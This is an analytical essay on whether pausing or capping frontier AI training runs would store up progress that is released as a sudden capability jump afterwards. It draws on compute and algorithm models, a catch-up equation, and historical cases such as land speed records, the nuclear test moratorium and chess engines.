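A pause might also keep researchers from finding new methods, because small tests can fail to show the value of a method whose benefits grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Half would have been possible even if everyone had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100s.

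The two findings can both be true. Barnett counts each innovation once, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a few account for most of the gains, and those few could be in the half that needed more compute. Barnett also finds that the compute requirements of the more demanding innovations double every year. But the caps in Barnett's study are far stricter than a ban on the largest runs. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would still allow experiments more than 700 times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. A ban on the largest runs alone would therefore probably slow the search for algorithms only moderately.

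A restriction on all research compute would slow it more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour stays the same and research compute falls by half, progress slows by 27%. If research compute falls by 90%, progress slows by 65%, about as much as in the pessimistic case above.

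Stopping only the largest runs could speed up research a little by freeing chips for experiments. If those runs used a fifth of research compute and all of that fifth went to experiments, progress would be about 11% faster according to the formula. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that developers may not be able to shift effort in this way. A company that could easily have made more algorithmic progress would probably have been doing so already, and staff who scale up runs may not be able to switch to inventing methods.

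Labour now includes AI systems. *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that they make engineers' work 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%. A pause would limit how good these systems get, but developers could still run more copies. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects AI's growing role in algorithmic research to accelerate progress even if training runs don't get much larger, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a long pause could store up a larger jump in capability than these calculations suggest.

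### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and most work on data doesn't require large runs. Companies can filter web text, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic data with existing models. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers. This work would stay legal during a pause on large runs, though developers might spend less on it if they couldn't train large models on the data.

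Gains from better data should also add to gains from other improvements. In Patel and Han's experiments, the separate effects of the dataset and the model recipe, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer could therefore improve its data during a pause without knowing exactly which model design it would later use.

But data that suits a small model may not suit a large one. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while large models can learn from more text of mixed quality. Patel and Han warn that aggressive filtering could hurt large models, because they would have to train on the same text many times. The gains from better data that developers measure during a pause might therefore shrink when they train at full scale.

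During a pause, developers would also run out of better models to distill. They could keep making small models that come close to their best existing one. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Anson Ho cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute.

Patel and Han think the main contribution of better model designs was to make larger amounts of compute usable, rather than to save compute, for example by keeping training stable on huge clusters. Engineers also have to adapt their software to each new hardware setup. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that buys more chips and runs them at 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%, until its engineers solve the new problems. Without large runs, developers might not discover these problems until the pause was over. The same fall in speed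 would at first reduce the 16-fold gain in the two-year example to about 11-fold.

### Later-stage training

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of progress that could continue without larger pretraining runs, as it did with GPT-5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, using Kaplan's figures, that several Claude Sonnet models also improved markedly with almost no change in pretraining loss. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks, the step from ordinary models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was as large as the step to the Transformer.

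Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers began to focus on reasoning and reinforcement learning. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these methods caused the acceleration. If they did, a pause limited to pretraining could leave much of normal progress unaffected.

Developers would use these improvements as they made them, so the gap between the best model on sale and the best they could train would grow more slowly. They could still apply the same methods to a larger pretrained model after the pause, and that model might benefit even more. If the restriction also covered large reinforcement learning runs, as OpenAI's summer halt did, more of the gains would remain unused.

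### Whether new chips would keep coming

No government has yet banned the largest training runs, so there is no direct evidence of how investors would react. These runs account for a small part of the demand for chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the total is probably less than half even with the AI divisions of Google and Meta included. Final training runs take only a minority of developers' research compute, so large runs must use less than a quarter of the world's AI compute, and probably much less.

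AI companies could easily use the chips freed by a ban to serve customers, at least at first, because demand for tokens has been growing faster than supply. An industry-wide pause would also help existing models keep their customers, because fewer competing models would be released.

The larger risk for chip makers is that investors would expect less from the future. AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion, and some of it makes sense only if models keep getting better. AI Impacts describes how progress leads to revenue, investment and new talent, which make further progress easier. A long pause could weaken each of these links. If existing models were good enough to sell to far more customers, the effect might take years to appear.

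Investment would also depend on how long investors expect the pause to last. A data centre ordered today may not open until after a two-year pause has ended, so a company that knows the end date has a reason to keep building. If the pause is open-ended, the company can't be sure that large runs will be allowed by the time the data centre opens. GATE can include uncertainty about the returns to AI, and its designers expect that uncertainty to reduce investment.

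Lower investment would eventually slow the improvement of chips as well as their production. In GATE, price-performance H grows at the rate

θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ,

where R is spending on hardware research, θ sets the overall pace and φ determines whether improvements get harder to find as chips get better. λ measures how strongly progress responds to spending. If λ were 0.5, halving the research budget would slow growth in price-performance by about 30%. Most chips that reach the market in the first year or two would come from designs already in development, so a short pause would hardly affect them.

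Data centres built during a pause might also be less useful for training. GATE notes that large runs need high-speed connections between chips, as well as extra power and cooling equipment. A company that expected only to serve customers could spend less on these connections. Some chips installed during the pause would then be of little use for a large run afterwards.

Assume that algorithms improve by 6x a year and that frontier compute normally grows by 4.8x a year. A two-year pause would then store 1.1 years of progress even if developers bought no new chips, because better algorithms would let them do more with the chips they already had. With constant spending on new chips, the pause would store 1.3 years. If the computing power available for a run grew by 2.3x a year, as the world's stock of Nvidia computing power has been doing, it would store 1.6 years. A halt in algorithmic progress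 would make a much larger difference, because with constant spending on new chips, the pause would then store only about three months of progress.

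## How fast developers could catch up once a restriction ends

A pause can store up a year or more of progress without causing a sudden jump, because developers still need time to turn better chips and methods into finished models. Progress after the pause will be only a little faster than usual if that takes several years, but more than a year's worth could arrive almost at once if it takes a few months.

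### Two simple models and one equation

In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts describes two simplified models of a leading developer that stops scaling up its training runs and later resumes. In one, growth continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves the developer permanently two years behind. In the other, the developer returns to the path it would have followed without the pause. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two, but doesn't know where. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports that land speed records fell between the two after the Second World War.

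Developers are unlikely to catch up fully because they learn from each run how to do the next one. In AI Impacts' example, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Finished models also help developers build the next ones by speeding up research, generating training data and bringing in money for chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that revenue at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. Developers would probably miss part of such growth during a pause.

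AI Impacts also asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, five years of missing progress would reduce its effective compute by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. But this calculation assumes that methods improve at the same rate whether or not anyone builds new models. If researchers discovered many of these methods by building the models in between, a developer that skips those years won't have them when it resumes.

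Both models are special cases of one equation. Let x be the natural logarithm of the effective compute in frontier runs, r its normal growth per year, and G the natural logarithm of the overhang. After the restriction ends,

dx/dt = r + G/τ

where τ (tau) is the catch-up time. If τ is infinite, the second term disappears and growth resumes at its old rate. If τ is close to zero, developers close the gap immediately.

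The two-year pause in the earlier example stores a 16-fold gain in effective compute, so G is ln 16, or about 2.8. Effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, so r is ln 12, or about 2.5. With a catch-up time of one year, growth starts at 2.5 + 2.8 = 5.3 a year, roughly double the normal rate. With a catch-up time of three months, it starts at 2.5 + 2.8/0.25 = 13.7 a year, more than five times the normal rate.

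The extra growth fades as developers use up the gap. If the effective compute available to them keeps growing at the normal rate, the gap after t years is G₀e^(−t/τ), where G₀ is its size when the restriction ends. The table gives the resulting progress in months of normal growth:

| Catch-up time τ | Initial speed | Progress in first three months | Progress in first year | 90% of gap closed after |
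|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.5x normal | 11.5 months | 25 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 3.2x | 8.3 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| 1 year | 2.1x | 6.0 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 2 years | 1.6x | 4.6 months | 17 months | 55 months |
| Infinite | 1x | 3.0 months | 12 months | Never |

In the first year after a restriction ends, developers who catch up in three months make only about five months more progress than developers who take a year. Nearly all of that difference arises in the first three months.

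Even if developers caught up instantly, they would recover only the 1.1 years of progress stored up during the two-year pause, unless they also spent more than they otherwise would have.

The catch-up time also determines whether a leading developer that pauses alone loses its lead. Suppose the developer falls six weeks behind its old path and has a catch-up time of three months. Three months after it resumes, it is still about two weeks behind that path.

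The equation applies only if the restriction ends suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways this could happen: a law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it for fear of a foreign rival. If the government instead raises a ceiling on compute in small steps, the ceiling determines the pace and τ matters much less.

### What sets the catch-up time

A developer can start to catch up by moving chips from other work to its final training runs. These runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's, according to Denain and Wu. In the two-year example, better hardware accounts for a 1.8-fold increase in compute per run. OpenAI could have achieved the same increase without new chips by raising the share for final runs from 9.6% to about 17.5% and running fewer experiments.

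Serving customers takes up another large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving users. A million H100s could handle dozens of training runs of GPT-4's size at once.

Some proposals for slowing AI would shift even more chips to customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of a developer's compute, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. If the developer moved everything back when the limit ended, its research compute would grow 3.4-fold. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as under the limit.

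AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter stopgap rule that would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. That would prevent frontier training, but the chips would stay in place, and companies could still generate data for later use and make models cheaper to run. They might therefore restart training quickly once the rule ended.

However, while tokens are in short supply, a developer that moved chips from serving customers to research would have to turn away paying users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may also be unable to reassign chips to research when cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft use them to offer the developers' models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute. If other developers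 published the same figures, outsiders could better estimate how quickly research might expand after a restriction.

A developer that needs more chips than it has must wait longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delay for investments of different sizes:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
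| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors may cause further delay, because they are likely to fund expansion in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. But xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical for a project of that size.

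These lead times wouldn't matter much if companies kept building during the pause. Even if they stopped, slow construction would do little to limit the initial surge in the two-year example, because better algorithms account for 2.2 of the 2.8 log units and better hardware for only 0.6. Suppose developers catch up on algorithms with a τ of three months and on hardware with a τ of two years. Growth would then start at

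2.5 + 2.2/0.25 + 0.6/2 = 11.6 a year,

which is still 4.6 times the normal speed.

Three months may be too short to catch up on algorithms, though. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that many improvements depend on earlier ones, so developers may need nearly as long to work through much of an overhang as they would have needed without a pause. After two years of small experiments, a developer might have dozens of new methods that it had never combined in a large run. If the first attempt failed, engineers would have to work out which method was responsible.

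A developer may also prefer to scale up to much larger runs in stages. If it increases compute per run at most tenfold at a time, and each stage takes six months of training and analysis, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP takes a year. Scaling in stages matters little in the two-year example, where compute per run rises only 1.8-fold, but it would matter more after a long cap during which companies had kept building data centres.

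Catching up takes at least as long as a training run. If pretraining took 90 days and later training and testing took, say, two months, the first new model would come out five months after the restriction ended. In the equation, progress is fastest on the first day, so the equation describes the average over several models better than the first few months. More chips could shorten the wait, but only up to a point.

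### AI systems that speed up research

AI systems could shorten the engineering work needed to catch up. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

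The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4x when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Researchers' own work must have sped up by more than overall progress has, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and new discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that research labour must become ten times faster to double the speed of overall progress. Cotra's colleagues at METR carried out the assessment, but Cotra did not work on it.

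Even if AI made engineering ten times as fast, it would shorten only part of the catch-up time. Suppose a developer would otherwise need 12 months: three for training, three for equipment to arrive and six for engineering. The faster engineering would cut the total to 6.6 months. In the two-year example, growth would then start at about 3.0 times the normal speed instead of 2.1.

After a long pause, developers might start with AI systems hardly better than those they had when the pause began. The first new model would then speed up work on the second, so growth could accelerate for a while instead of slowing as the equation predicts.

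### Why steady growth can look like a sudden step

Developers release models one at a time, so the public sees progress in steps even when the underlying growth is smooth. If effective compute grows by 2.5 natural-log units a year and a developer releases a major model every six months, each model has about 3.5 times the effective compute of the one before.

Suppose the same developer starts a run on the day the two-year pause ends, uses the whole overhang and releases the model five months later. After 29 months without a larger model, the public would see a single step of 2.8 log units, slightly more than twice the usual size. The step in capability would be smaller if the developer had improved its existing models in the meantime.

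Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how to measure such a step. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that it scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At the previous rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken six months instead of two, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the trend.

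Progress looked sudden partly because Anthropic had released only some of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that if we count only public models, progress can look like a single step at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the data look more like a lasting acceleration.

Diminishing returns make a jump in capability smaller than the increase in compute might suggest. For example, if the part of pretraining loss that better training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is effective compute, then a 16-fold increase in C reduces that part by 13%. Reducing the remainder by another 13% takes another 16-fold increase.

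A lower loss also doesn't immediately make a model more useful. Kaplan gives examples from OpenAI's models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 compared with 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index (137 compared with 149). A developer that had fully caught up in pretraining might therefore still need months of reinforcement learning to get the full benefit.

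Reinforcement learning may have provided a kind of catch-up growth, because developers initially used little compute for it and could expand it quickly. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has recently grown by about 10x a year, compared with 3x before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

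Thresholds can have the opposite effect to diminishing returns. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 13% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.5% it succeeds 61% of the time. With normal releases, users might see all three models in turn. After a pause, they might move straight from the first to the third, and see AI go from rarely completing the task to usually completing it.

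How large a step seems depends on what we measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. At the rates above, 1.1 years of progress would add about 18 points to Anthropic's index and make the tasks AI can complete about 13 times as long. Both figures could describe the same model, but the second sounds much more dramatic.

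### Whether an overhang could cause a large jump

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts found that jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress were rare in any technology, and had verified only around five.

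An overhang alone is very unlikely to cause a ten-year step. The two-year pause produces a step of 1.1 years, and a ten-year step would need an overhang of about 70 billion-fold (a gap of 25 natural log units).

Even the smaller step counts as a discontinuity only when compared with the flat period during the pause. By that measure, the first new model is 1.1 years ahead, though it is still behind the pre-pause growth trend. AI Impacts leaves the choice of how to extrapolate to judgement.

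A reader replying to *Against “argument from overhang risk”* reaches a more alarming figure, a 32,000-fold gain after a three-year pause, and calls it a "large discontinuous change". That implies growth of about 32-fold a year. If AI normally progressed that fast, the pause would have stored three years of progress. At the 12-fold annual rate used here, it would have stored 4.2 years, which would require chips and algorithms together to improve faster during the pause than effective compute normally grows.

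A larger jump would need something more than the overhang, such as an important threshold or a feedback loop. AI Impacts considers several reasons to expect one near AGI and finds none of them convincing:

- **A threshold in value.** If guns became a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would pay far more to reach that speed. The gun would improve suddenly, but much of the gain in value would go into its higher cost.
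- **Overtaking people.** People differ widely in skill, and AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks, so there is no single moment when it becomes competitive.
- **Mass copying.** Developers can run many copies of a new system, but these normally replace many copies of something slightly worse.
- **Self-improvement.** Feedback loops are common, and very few of them become fast enough to dominate everything else.

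Some of these replies hold only if developers can act as soon as an improvement is worth paying for, so a restriction on training weakens them. A cap could stop developers just below a valuable threshold, however much they would pay to cross it. AI Impacts also concluded that extra hardware could cause a jump near AGI only if the opportunity to use it appeared suddenly. It knew of no particular reason to expect this, but the sudden end of a compute cap would be one.

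AI Impacts accepts that copying can amplify an existing discontinuity, so mass copying could make the jump after a pause larger. If the first model after a pause is more than a year ahead of its predecessor, its copies will replace something much further behind them than usual.

The evidence on self-improvement has also changed. AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if there were strong reasons to expect an unusually fast and persistent feedback loop. METR has now estimated that AI assistance is speeding up progress at Anthropic, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

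Such a loop could enlarge a jump if, for example, each year's worth of progress doubled the speed of research. Starting from today's speed, a developer would need about nine months to make the first 1.1 years' worth of progress. If an overhang lets the developer make that progress with a single model, it skips those nine months and makes the next year's worth in four. Without a pause, research would have been just as fast at the same level of capability, but the developer would have taken longer to reach that level.

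Whether the loop can continue depends partly on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* describes a disagreement between Tom Davidson and Epoch AI. Davidson thinks that limited compute might not slow a software-driven acceleration until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that if research needs both compute and intellectual work together, the acceleration will stall when compute runs short. A shortage may be least likely just after a restriction ends, when developers can move large numbers of chips back into research. A feedback loop running on those chips is probably the most plausible way for an overhang of about a year to become a much larger jump, but the loop would have to be strong enough to cause very rapid progress even without a pause.

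## Whether other technologies jumped after a pause

No one has restarted AI development after a long, industry-wide pause, so any figure for the catch-up time is a guess. Other technologies could provide evidence if something stopped their progress for a while and then let it resume. AI Impacts looked for such cases in 2023.

The survey looked for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a new law, halted a technology that had been improving steadily. Some important input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures, had to keep improving during the halt. Afterwards, the better input had to produce unusually fast progress back towards the old trend. Halts caused by technical difficulties didn't count, because a pause imposed by policy would stop work that could otherwise have continued.

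The data came from two collections. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) studied sudden jumps in 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to explosives. Its researchers began with about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and eventually measured 38 trends. By 2020 they had linked 63 events to jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress, compared with about five they had verified earlier. The second collection, the Performance Curve Database, has 135 entries, most of which give a product's yearly cost and output. The author looked through several hundred graphs in all, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later legalised.

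Land speed records were the only case that fitted the pattern of a jump after a pause, and they fitted it only partly. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then rose quickly back to its old trend, but it stalled because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once, not because anyone had stopped engineers from working on them. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones.

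Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, did come from outside the industry. Producers abroad kept working and industrial methods improved, so American brewers and distillers might have restarted with much lower costs. The author found no comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that prices fell sharply.

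### Land speed records

Between 1922 and 1939, drivers raised the land speed record from 134 to 368 miles per hour, or by about 13.6 mph a year. The Second World War then moved industry to military work. The table compares later records with a straight line through those of 1922 and 1939:

| Date | Driver | Engine | Record (mph) | Earlier trend (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | John Cobb | Piston | 368 | 368 |
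| September 1947 | John Cobb | Piston | 394 | 477 |
| August 1963 | Craig Breedlove | Jet | 407 | 693 |
| October 1964 | Art Arfons | Jet | 537 | 709 |
| November 1965 | Craig Breedlove | Jet | 601 | 724 |
| October 1970 | Gary Gabelich | Rocket | 622 | 791 |

Just before Breedlove set his first record, the land speed record was about 300 mph below its old trend. Drivers closed nearly 60% of that gap in 27 months, which corresponds to a catch-up time τ of about two and a half years. They never reached the old trend, and by 1970 they were falling further behind it again.

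Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. The sport's rules were also an obstacle, because the governing body for cars required the engine to drive the wheels. The sport's two governing bodies did not agree to recognise jet cars for the overall record until December 1964. The surge came almost two decades after the war, once drivers could get the engines.

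The measured size of a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds jumps equal to 12, 13, 25 and 13 years of progress at the previous rate when it divides the history into several straight trends, but none of more than ten years when it uses a single trend. The first of these jumps, in October 1964, raised the record from 413 to 434 mph. That is about 12 years of progress at the 1.8 mph a year seen in the slow period just before it, but only a year and a half at the pre-war rate.

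Land speed records also had little economic or military value. Even the most expensive cars cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. The survey suggests that if more had been at stake, somebody might have built a jet car earlier, and progress would have been smoother.

### Warships after the Washington Naval Treaty

A reader of the survey proposed warships as a better example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped countries from building new battleship fleets until it lapsed in 1936. Aircraft and their engines kept improving, which made aircraft carriers much more powerful. By the reader's figures, the US Navy's total tonnage then rose from 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Its carrier fleet grew about eightfold over the war, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one.

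There was an apparent overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. A conversation with a naval historian also gave reason to distrust the tonnage data, which mixed warships with auxiliary ships and active ships with those in reserve. Some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten, and no available dataset for the period appeared accurate even to within a factor of two.

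Better data would not settle the matter, because the United States was at war, and a country's naval tonnage depends mostly on how much of its income it spends on ships. The historian argued that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, and that without a treaty or a war it would not have had more than thirty large ones in 1945. The reader replied that the speed of American growth after restraint ended was what mattered, because Japan's plans were inadequate to meet it.

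That reply makes a fair point about the danger of a sudden build-up, but it doesn't show that the treaty caused one. The growth would count as catch-up from an overhang only if it came from improvements that had accumulated under the treaty, such as better aircraft, and not just from a larger budget, and we can't tell from tonnage whether it did.

Naval development also continued under the treaty. Much of the ingenuity that might have gone into larger ships went into getting around the limits. American designers got more performance out of ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weights, and Japan eventually withdrew.

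### Nuclear tests after the moratorium

The moratorium on nuclear tests has clearer dates and better numbers. The United States stopped testing on 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed on 15 September. The Arms Control Association gives these yearly totals:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | All countries |
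|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 50 |

Nuclear testing resumed at a fast pace after the moratorium, but the surge didn't make up for all the missing tests. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, compared with 34 in all of 1958. In 1962 the world total was 53% higher than in the last year before the moratorium. Even with the surge, the worldwide average fell from 86 tests a year in 1957 and 1958 to 60 a year from 1959 to 1963.

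The case clearly meets the condition of an outside halt. It probably meets the condition of improving inputs too, since the moratorium stopped explosions but not design work, so untested designs could accumulate. The comparison with 1958 may understate the surge, because governments probably hurried to finish tests before the moratorium began. Cold War tensions may also have increased both countries' testing in 1962.

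The larger problem is that the number of tests doesn't measure how good the weapons were. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, counts explosions that governments or international bodies announced or reported. A laboratory can carry out three years of postponed tests in a few months without making three years of progress on its weapons. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that a well-funded programme can restart quickly, but weak evidence that capability jumps after a pause.

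### Newer programs on older computers

Chess allows a more direct measurement, because new programs can run on old or simulated computers. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, with less and less computation per game. Hippke estimated that it could have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on an ordinary PC from 1994. Kasparov actually lost in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke put the overhang at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

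A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the experiment with a better measure of old computers' speed. This time, Stockfish 8 needed a PC from 1997 to reach Kasparov's level. PC programs actually reached that level in about 2006, so the gap was still around nine years.

The value of extra compute also varied widely. Halving Stockfish's compute lowered its Elo rating, a measure of chess players' strength, by 14 points at the highest setting and 335 points at the lowest.

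These experiments measure how much of a later ability earlier hardware could already have supported with better algorithms, which is the older sense of "overhang". In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposed also running old programs on new machines to find out how much programs had simply adapted to faster computers.

It was harder to test how much new hardware helps an old chess engine. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) matched the 1990s program Rebel 6 against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the result couldn't show how large the gap was. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, but good PCs had become only about eight times as fast. The faster PCs closed 30% to 50% of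 the rating gap, depending on which ratings Hippke used. All the games were short, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

This second experiment is closer to what a pause would do. If chess programmers had stopped work in 2013 and restarted in 2021, faster computers alone would have given their old program 30–50% of the eight years' progress on the first day, or about two and a half to four years' worth. The share would probably be smaller in AI. In the earlier example of a two-year pause, better chips made up for only about 12% of the missed progress.

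Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both tests on programs that solve logic puzzles. Given a formula made of true-or-false statements, such a program has to find out whether any combination of answers makes the whole formula true. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems:

| Best result, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
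| Programs from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

New hardware alone added 20 problems and new software alone added 33, but the two together added 122. Much of the new software's benefit therefore appeared only on faster machines. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI algorithms. The exact figures depend on the choice of problems, and Fichte and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to other sets.

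The overhang in chess never led to a sudden jump. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. It jumped by four years' worth in 2008, which Hippke thinks is an artefact of that particular rating list. Programmers discovered better methods gradually and used them as they went, so they never began using all of the hardware's unused potential at once.

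Chess programmers also needed faster computers to find some of those methods. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of quick games, which would have taken far longer on a PC from 1997. Programmers at the time therefore couldn't have closed the whole nine-year gap, even though the old hardware could have run the finished program.

### How much a lack of examples shows

The survey probably included very few graphs that contain a halt imposed from outside, and only those can show what happens after one. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes 62 of the series in the Performance Curve Database. Technologies were chosen by the availability of data and needed at least ten years of figures with none missing, so an industry that shut down completely for a few years would probably not have qualified. According to the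 paper, annual production in the database also rarely fell much.

The study of discontinuities has a different bias, because its researchers picked technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps. If catch-up after a pause commonly caused jumps, they should have found more cases of it. In the survey, jumps followed accelerating growth more often than they followed a pause. But this shows only that pauses are not a major cause of jumps, which would be true even if every pause ended in a jump, as long as pauses were rare.

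A handful of cases can't show much about how often pauses lead to catch-up. Suppose we had five clear examples of outside pauses and none led to catch-up. If catch-up followed 45% of all pauses, we would still see this result about 5% of the time, so we could barely rule out a rate that high. With three examples, we could barely rule out a rate of 63%. The real record is weaker still, because it contains one partial success, a restart in nuclear testing that may not count, and several cases with poor data.

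The survey nevertheless concludes that AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to catch up. This conclusion is based less on the number of cases than on the author's reasons for expecting catch-up to be rare. One reason is that governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

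Another reason is that money and skilled people move elsewhere. Nuclear power plants were getting cheaper in the United States until safety regulation tightened. Even advocates of looser rules expect costs to return only to roughly their 1960s level, not to fall to where the earlier trend would have led by now. One reader agreed that a full recovery was unlikely but expected some catch-up, with slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster growth after that.

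The main objection to comparing AI with other technologies is that AI may depend more on inputs developed by others. Most technologies improve mainly through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. But if AI is limited mainly by compute, other people will keep making compute cheaper during the pause. In that case, the most relevant precedent is land speed records, which depended heavily on engines developed for aircraft and did show catch-up after a pause.

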